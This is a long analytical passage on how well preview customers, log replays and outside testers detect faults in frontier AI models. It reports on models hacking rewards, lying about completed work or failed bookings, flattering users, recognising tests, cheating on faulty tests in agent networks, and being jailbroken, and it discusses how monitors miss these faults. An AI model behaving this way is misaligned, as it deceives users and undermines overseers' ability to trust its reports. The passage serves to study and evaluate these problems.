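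The results for Sol suggest that the type of conversation replayed matters. Replayed chats implied that it would make fewer false claims about finished work, while replayed coding sessions revealed more serious misbehaviour. These results don't contradict each other because they measure different things, but a developer who replayed only the chats would have missed the misbehaviour in the coding sessions.

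OpenAI's attempt to replay public data supports the same conclusion. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that replaying these conversations predicted recent ChatGPT failure rates to within a factor of about three on average. The replays also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to the real rate, so old conversations can reveal faults peculiar to a new model. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat consists largely of short chats, which are a poor guide to how an agent behaves when it works for hours with tools.

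A lighthouse customer could help more by sharing data than by giving opinions. If a bank let the developer replay a month of its agents' work with each new model, the developer could look for failures that nobody at the bank had noticed. But a realistic replay needs a copy of the files the agents worked on, and few banks will want to share them.

### What developers could see of their partners' work

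A developer can study only the conversations that somebody has kept. Some large companies negotiate zero data retention, which means the developer does not store their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request.

Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview for two months before Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on 9 June. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists no models earlier than Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Some partners may have used Mythos Preview through AWS, Amazon's cloud service, where it launched on 7 April according to AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview*. AWS's *Data retention* confirms that nothing changed for Claude models older than Fable 5.

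A partner that already had zero retention may therefore have found hundreds of flaws with Mythos Preview and left Anthropic no conversations to study, though the partners' private agreements could have required more than the public rules did. According to a third-party digest of Anthropic's system card, classifiers also monitored the partners' use live for signs of misuse but did not block it.

Partners who moved to Mythos 5 in June came under the 30-day rule. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule is meant to catch attacks that become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as an automated warning of possible harm. This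 is a sensible way to find hostile users, but it is less likely to find an agent that quietly skipped a test, because that conversation looks harmless.

For the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI applied each organisation's existing agreement, so the terms probably varied. Under the standard API terms in force in November, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days, which would cover the whole thirteen-day preview. These logs may include prompts and answers. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs, but OpenAI can withdraw this option for particular models by giving written notice.

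Customers with the strictest terms are often in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare, so the logs are likely to be sparsest where a hidden error could do the most harm.

Even when a log exists, the developer may not be able to read it. AWS stores its customers' Fable 5 conversations for up to 30 days and reviews them itself, without sharing them with Anthropic. This seems to be a change, because in June AWS required customers to permit sharing with the model's developer before using certain models.

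### Monitoring without reading the conversations

Both companies have since designed ways to look for problems in data that their own staff can't see.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Software compares related conversations, which stay either in the customer's own storage or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. When the software detects a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity but doesn't see the conversation. OpenAI's reasons for building the system include misuse and agents that exceed their instructions, for instance by continuing to act after the user has told them to stop.

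Anthropic announced its own version in September, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of the logs and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. FIS, a financial technology company and Glasswing participant, plans to have the warnings sent directly to its security team. Until the system is ready, some customers can use Fable 5 with zero retention, so the 30-day rule no longer covers everyone.

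This kind of monitoring is better than keeping nothing. It could catch a failure that no employee noticed, and a developer that receives the signals could combine them to spot a failure that many customers share.

Counts are hard to interpret without the conversations, though. Suppose that 35 answers in every 100,000 involve calculator hacking, and that a detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags one honest answer in 1,000. It will raise about 135 flags, about 100 of them false. A developer that sees only the total can't tell this apart from 135 real cases. Someone has to read the flagged answers, and under these schemes only the customer's staff can do that.

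Engineers can't reproduce a failure from only a category and a severity score. They need details from the customer, so the customer still has to report the failure even when the software helps detect it.

### Failures that leave no trace in the log

Some harm happens after the conversation ends. Suppose an agent writes a payment program with a subtle security hole, the user thanks it, and a thief exploits the hole six months later. The log would include the user's thanks but no record of the theft. OpenAI's graders labelled only the model's final response in each conversation, so they could catch this failure only by spotting the hole in the code.

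The log may also be deleted before anyone wants it. A developer that deletes ordinary logs after 30 days would have had nothing left to examine by the time the Australian government heard of the Medicare breach, unless it had already flagged the session.

Old conversations are also a weak guide to new kinds of use. OpenAI could replay what people had asked GPT-5.5, but the public had not yet used its new agent, ChatGPT Work. People give a model harder tasks once they learn it can do them. Changes in what people asked caused only modest errors within the GPT-5 series, but Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold after a large jump in capability.

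Preview partners are valuable here because they start making the new requests weeks before the public does. A developer could add their conversations to the sample and replay them with each later version of the model. But the developer should be careful about drawing conclusions from a single fortnight. For a typical category, failure rates varied more during one model's time in ChatGPT than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

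A failure that the grader doesn't recognise is harder to deal with, because the check after release won't expose it. OpenAI uses the same grader before and after release. If that grader missed half of all lies about tools, both in the replays and in real use, the forecast of 198 per 100,000 would still be close to the observed 207, but the true rate would be above 400.

To detect deception, the graders rely heavily on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. For example, OpenAI counts a made-up fact as deception when the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was untrue. If a future model reasons less legibly or learns to hide its intentions, the measured rate of deception will fall even if the model is no more honest. Anthropic admitted in the system card for Mythos Preview that mistakes it discovered late in testing had already put it at risk of overestimating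 how reliably it could monitor models' reasoning.

People could estimate how much a grader misses by reading a random sample of the answers it passed. This would work for common failures but be slow for rare ones. Even if a grader missed every case of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, people would have to read nearly 3,000 answers, on average, to find one.

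## Experiments on what users notice and what their approval rewards

Reading more answers only helps if the reader can tell a good answer from a bad one. Even honest customers can misjudge a model, and experiments have measured how badly. Developers also train models partly on users' ratings, so if users consistently approve of a certain fault, training may produce more of it.

### Programmers who felt faster than they were

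*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that the evaluator METR ran that year to find out whether AI sped up experienced programmers. Sixteen programmers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

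The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The confidence interval is wide, from 2% to 39% longer, but even its low end is far from a 20% saving. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off than the programmers, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The programmers could generally tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, and the trial relied on their own reports of how long they spent on each task. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, perhaps because nobody does the same task both with and without it. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and an easier hour may feel shorter. A preview customer who says that a model saves the team a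 day a week is also guessing how long the work would have taken without it.

The trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. This time the original programmers were about 18% faster with AI and the new ones about 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero.

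METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because its experiment was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove others away. It concluded that the data gave an unreliable signal and began redesigning the study, considering options such as shorter, more intensive experiments and fixed tasks.

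So programmers who now say that AI speeds them up are probably right, but METR still warns that estimates of how much can be quite unreliable. In material on its May survey of AI use, METR (2026) said the most severe problem with surveys is that respondents have difficulty with complex quantitative questions.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Misjudging an hour's work does little harm, but the same weakness matters more when a developer trains a model on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the main model to get high predicted ratings. This can reward answers that look correct to the raters even when they are wrong.

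*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference on two small models. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

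Training raised the judges' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The judges also accepted many more wrong answers:

| Task and what the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

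In the first of these set-ups, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The students were still careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote, while wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first one. The trained model's code was also harder to follow, which pushed the students towards relying on tests. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

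The programming result depends on a crude reward, which the researchers chose because the students tended to write simple tests. A serious developer would use more demanding tests. The general preferences, however, came from a widely used public source of user votes. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and those models misled the judges far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed approval caused the problem, at least in models of that size and with judges in a hurry.

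In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one scenario, a user asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating. After training, the model often told users that the booking had succeeded.

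In another scenario, which resembled therapy, the researchers made 2% of the simulated users gullible or overdependent and had them reward the model for encouraging things like drug use. The model learned to encourage such behavior in these users while giving the other 98% proper advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language hardly changed.

The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out bad conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then began talking users out of the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

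The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers had written them so that harmful answers could win good ratings. It therefore can't measure how many real users would reward such behaviour. It does show how a model can treat a few people badly without any complaint reaching the developer, because the people it harms rate it well.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning its responses favoured pleasing users over being honest. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

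OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

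Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old model. These users seemed to like the new model.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some worried about its change in tone and style. None of them explicitly named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company launched the model despite the testers' unease because the users' signals were positive, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

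OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had trained the model on thumbs-up ratings and then used similar ratings to help decide whether to release it, so any bias in them would have counted in the model's favour both times. Users also judge a single answer more easily than a pattern. Praise for one business plan is pleasant and becomes suspicious only when every plan gets it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

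OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and publish the known limitations of each update. These changes deal directly with what went wrong. The company also planned an "alpha" phase in which users could volunteer feedback before a launch. That may help if OpenAI asks volunteers to look for faults, but if it only asks whether they like the model, it could repeat the mistake of relying on users' approval, this time from a more enthusiastic group.

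OpenAI didn't publish the A/B results, so outsiders can't tell how much users liked the update. The company could at least reverse the faulty update within days.

### Flattery since then

Later experiments suggest that the A/B test result wasn't a fluke. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality than a less flattering model's, both in imagined situations and in live conversations. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, including its integrity.

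Users like flattery only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared answers ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Participants recognised which answers were more sycophantic. Their ratings peaked at moderate support and fell when the praise became excessive. Users will probably be annoyed by a model that praises every idea lavishly, but they may like one that is slightly too agreeable.

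By contrast, Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied how users treat a model that disagrees with them. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and without any of these instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without these instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

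In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of these versions. In another, 198 people used one to improve emails, including a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly.

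A developer that compared the versions by customer satisfaction would have rejected the one that best resisted pressure to say false things. Neither sycophantic version, however, scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. These users weren't knowingly preferring falsehoods, since the policy questions had no correct answers, and some people may just have disliked a blunt tone.

Ratings from real use support the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Conversations flagged as potentially distorting a person's beliefs or values, or leading them to act against those values, got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

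Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. In a separate sample of conversations, some people thanked Claude for revealing a supposed conspiracy, then ended relationships or confronted the people they thought were behind it. But ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgments, often with signs of regret. For example, a user might have sent a romantic message drafted by Claude and then felt that "it wasn't me".

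This evidence is observational, and people who rate conversations aren't typical users. In the wider sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs. Still, the pattern makes sense, because people can rate a harm they have recognised, but someone who still believes in the conspiracy has no reason to complain.

### Work that only looks finished

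Preview partners mostly use models for work rather than personal advice, so false reports of completed work concern them more than flattery. OpenAI's replays of GPT-5.6 found such reports in ChatGPT, and they are common in programming too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports by coding agents against records of the agents' actions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%).

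In one case, a user asked an agent to repair a database with missing tables. The agent changed the code and said the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent found the cause only after the user challenged it. Its new routine was throwing away every instruction it was supposed to run, because each began with a comment.

The user caught this easily because the server failed again. Yang and colleagues drew their details about false claims from cases where a user had objected, so their work doesn't show how many other false claims users accept.

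*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what users miss. In its experiment, 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, defective in a way that made an automatic check fail, or defective in a way that passed the check. Participants readily spotted the faulty code when the check failed. When faulty code passed, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Some ran only general checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

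In earlier interviews for the same study, one person admitted that they didn't go through much of an agent's work "unless it is not working". This is a reasonable way to save time, but it leaves faults undetected when they cause no obvious failure.

Users can miss harm that develops slowly, even when the work is correct. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who used an agent to write the code for a web application with people who wrote it themselves with a chatbot's help. The agent improved accuracy on the first task, but its users understood their code less well, and it didn't help them extend that code accurately. They still preferred the agent. A company might not discover their poorer understanding until the agent is unavailable and somebody has to repair the program.

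Users are therefore fairly good at judging what they run into at work, such as a helpful answer, an annoying refusal or a program that crashes, but poor at judging flattery, false reports of finished work and harm that builds up slowly, because nothing prompts them to look for these. They can also misjudge usefulness. The programmers in METR's study were fairly critical of the AI's suggestions, accepting fewer than 44% of them, but still misjudged whether the tool saved them time overall.

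### Whether expert customers do better

A developer could reply that its preview partners are security engineers, banks and software companies, with specialist staff and ways to check results that ordinary users lack. This argument has some merit. OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o that hadn't shown up in users' ratings, and the Glasswing partners could confirm a software flaw by examining their own code.

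Medicine provides some of the best evidence on experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

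Experience helped a lot, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers invented the suggestions and made nearly a third of the later ones wrong, so a real product could do less damage. But doctors would have even more reason to stop checking a product that is usually right.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology with a tool that cited its sources. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the tool's answer and citations and could change their own answer. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

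The citations worked less well as a safeguard. When physicians were right and the tool was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the tool, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign convincing citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, the physicians had looked at the evidence, as careful experts should, and often gave up the right answer afterward.

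Expertise seems to help most when the expert can check a result against something the model didn't supply. Restarting the server was such a check, but reading sources the tool had chosen was not. The students' simple tests were a weak check because training had rewarded programs for passing tests like them. Software can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with the record of its actions. It scored about 93% on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, roughly 13 points more than the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. But the detector needs the full record, which some customers won't let a developer keep.

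A developer could also measure how much its partners miss by planting faults in practice tasks, as Dissanayake and colleagues did. If a partner's staff reported 12 of 40 planted faults, the reporting rate for faults of that kind would be about 30%. At that rate, the hypothetical preview of 700,000 trouble-free sessions would support a limit of about 14 failures per million instead of 4.3. Even that might be too optimistic, because people look harder when they know they are in an exercise than they do in ordinary work, and a developer can only plant the kinds of fault it has thought of.

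## Tests for capabilities and behaviours that ordinary use does not bring out

Planted faults test whether a partner's staff notice a failure, but staff can only notice failures that occur during their work. Finding capabilities and behaviours that ordinary use does not bring out takes deliberate testing. A model may have an unsafe capability that never appears at work because nobody there asks for it, or because using it takes expert prompting and a lot of computing power. Other behaviour appears only when many agents work together.

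### A flaw nobody had a reason to look for

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for checking that a message or website is authentic. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a US government competition for new standards, where it survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster way to break it. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage.

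The attack relies on a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited before. For a small version of the scheme, it cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack endangered no one. The person running the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave the model project-management advice.

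The partners in Project Glasswing had been using the same model since before 7 April, nearly four months earlier. The actual gap was shorter, because Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, though it doesn't say when the model found it. But the model presumably already had the ability when the partners first used it.

The partners had little chance of discovering the flaw in HAWK. They were looking for programmers' mistakes in their own software, and this flaw was in the mathematics of a scheme that nobody used yet. The $100 million in credits shared among about 50 partners averages $2 million each, enough for twenty such attacks, but a bank's security team had no reason to spend any of it on HAWK.

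One success doesn't show how often the model would succeed at this kind of work. On several other ciphers and related methods, the model's improvements had so far all been less than tenfold.

### When the model says it can't be done

A second result in the same post shows that a model's first answer can mislead. Another Anthropic researcher asked Mythos Preview to improve on the best attacks against a weakened form of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic. At first the model declined to try, writing that there was nothing easy to find because "this is the most-studied block cipher in existence".

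The researcher replied that models tend to treat the problem as impossible and need a good amount of prompting. The model then rewrote its own working instructions to look for new ideas. It spent the next three days on a harder version of the task, during which the researcher sent only three substantive messages. None were technical, and they mostly told the model to keep aiming for something worth publishing. The model eventually found a method 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The method breaks only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and needs an impractical amount of data, so it is no use to a real attacker.

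A customer who asked the same question would probably have accepted the first answer and concluded that the model couldn't do it. Even with the final answer, they might not have been able to tell whether it was correct. Two of Anthropic's researchers took nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to confirm because they could run it and see that it worked.

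Computing limits can hide a capability in the same way. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5 on simulated network attacks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Mythos Preview produced about a billion tokens while developing the AES attack. AISI later found that raising such limits changes how difficult a task agents can solve and how fast the best models seem to be improving.

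OpenAI describes its own test results as a lower bound on what a model might do with better prompting, further training or more time. Customers' results are also a lower bound, usually a much looser one, because customers are paying for tokens and will give up sooner than testers do.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Some dangers depend on what people can do with a model's help, so a good test has to include people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI helped beginners with laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

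The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. In the summer of 2025 they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, where they received goals but no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

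Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to succeed, and there were so few successes that the trial lost most of its statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it, and it would have missed a tripling about a quarter of the time.

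The other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

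The trial also does not show what a trained biologist could do with the same models. The models often recommended wrong DNA sequences, and beginners usually couldn't catch these errors, though an expert might have. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. They warned against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and newer models have come out since.

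Results from written tests are more alarming. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% on a set of virology questions, while expert virologists had averaged 22.1%. But Hong and colleagues had chosen their models partly for high scores on tests like these, and the models still helped only modestly in the laboratory. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as high-risk in biology as a precaution, and accepts that laboratory studies may change this classification. The precaution seems sensible, since the only large trial tested older models.

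Lighthouse customers would not have produced this evidence. Based on average attendance, the participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, half of them in a comparison group without AI that no company would have set up. The participants' opinions would have been a poor substitute for the measurements, because those with AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

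### Attacking the safeguards

The 700,000 GPU-hours that OpenAI spent searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would have kept a single processor busy for about 80 years.

The best jailbreak found in testing was worrying because it barely reduced Sol's hacking ability. With blocking switched off, Sol completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. OpenAI judged each jailbreak by whether the model could finish such tasks with all the safeguards on, often over hundreds of steps. This is a better measure than whether the model gives one forbidden answer, because a real cyberattack takes many steps.

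Even so, the search did not replace human attackers, who later found universal jailbreaks that it had missed. They had also succeeded with the previous model. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times but sent AISI a misconfigured version, so AISI couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reported that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks that its other outside red-teamers had found and verified, but this is little evidence that it would block new ones.

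Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI also collected feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners, but these partners, like most customers, had little reason to attack the safeguards.

Developers can use expert attacks to improve their safeguards. AISI found that one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other, at least for some kinds of request. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model it described in September, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. These figures measure resistance to the attacks that testers tried and don't show how well the models would resist attackers who adapt.

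### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead when the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Researchers usually measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by searching the model's written reasoning for signs of it.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found such signs in 16% of its samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. AISI found them in 3.2% of samples when it gave Sol ordinary safety research to do, and in 9% when it placed the model partway through an act of sabotage.

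The fall from 43% to 16% is uncertain. In April, OpenAI reported Apollo's figure for GPT-5.5 as 22.1%, perhaps from a different version or set of tests. For Astra, Forkast reported 41.1% at high reasoning effort, which may be a different measure again. Apollo also pointed out that a lower figure could mean either that the model recognises fewer tests or that it recognises as many but writes about it less.

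Tests for serious misbehaviour are easier for a model to recognise, because they have to tempt it, and strange, tempting situations look like tests. If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, the measured rate will be too low. The error would be small enough for most purposes if recognition were random: a model that misbehaves in 2% of real uses and recognises a random 16% of tests would have a measured rate of 1.68%. OpenAI found almost no reasoning about grading or monitoring when it replayed real conversations in deployment simulation, but much more when it gave the model impossible coding tasks.

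In one test, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score below 50%, to see whether it would hide its abilities. The model scored 99.6%, so it did not appear to hide them. But it showed awareness of being tested in 52% of these samples, and in none of the samples where it had no reason to do badly. The result therefore doesn't show what the model would have done if it had been less obvious that this was a test.

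A test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes it is in a toy environment may be careless with files it would otherwise protect. Models also guess wrong about tests. In one of Apollo's assessments, Sol completely misunderstood the test's purpose in about 70% of samples.

Alignment tests matter more now, because OpenAI made one a condition of using Astra even inside the company. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Preview customers have an advantage because their work isn't a test. A model that behaves well only when it identifies a task as a test is less likely to behave well for them.

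### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Agents working together can do things that the same agents rarely do alone. In the HAWK work, one agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible, and a second found a way to make it work. The two then exchanged messages until they agreed they had an attack.

Bad ideas can spread in the same way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Vaid told the agents not to use tricks to get past the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family.

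When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In small teams that could read each other's earlier submissions, 94% of the agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Every network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and no submission was marked as accepted. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

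A small trial of single agents could have measured the 7% quite accurately and still missed all of this. A large trial could have missed it too if no agent cheated first. In a related experiment, only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when they had no earlier work to look at. The rule of three doesn't apply here because it assumes that one session doesn't affect another. A preview might run for two weeks with almost no cheating, and thousands of cases could still appear in a single week after release.

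Customers could also easily miss the cheating, because cheating code passes the tests they can see. A team in which most of the agents cheated would look like one that had solved the problem. Catching cheats doesn't fully stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats cheated anyway.

The 44% rate is not a forecast for any real company, because cheating depends heavily on the task and also on the model. In the network experiment, none of the 3,055 submissions on a second problem contained a cheat, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one broken test. The experiments do establish that a low rate of cheating among agents working alone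 is a poor guide to the rate in a group. Vaid recommends letting agents see each other's graded work during safety tests, which would take few extra resources.

### What testers get that customers don't

How much a tester can find depends partly on how much access the developer gives. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes three depths of model access. With black-box access, a tester can send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal signals, the classifiers' responses and the ability to train the model further. White-box access gives a tester all of the model's internals, including the signals used in training. The paper defines three access levels by combining these depths with the amount of background information a tester receives. It suggests the first level for minor updates and the third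 for models that are much more capable than earlier ones.

Limited access tends to make a model look safer than it is. If the model refuses a dangerous request, a tester who sees only the refusal may not know whether it could have helped. Testing a version that refuses less often helps to settle this. According to OpenAI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received such a version of GPT-5.5 and switched to it whenever the ordinary version refused a hacking task.

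Time matters just as much. Testers with only a week, as outside evaluators of two Claude Sonnet models had in 2025, can run existing tests but can rarely build new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

| | Outside testers | Preview customers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Often a week; over a month for some red-teamers of GPT-5.6 | Up to thirteen days for GPT-5.6; months for Mythos Preview |
| Access | Sometimes includes versions with fewer refusals and the classifiers' verdicts | Usually the product as sold |
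| Expertise | Making models fail | Their own business and its software |
| Realism | Simplified systems that the model may recognise as a test | Real work, with real data and consequences |

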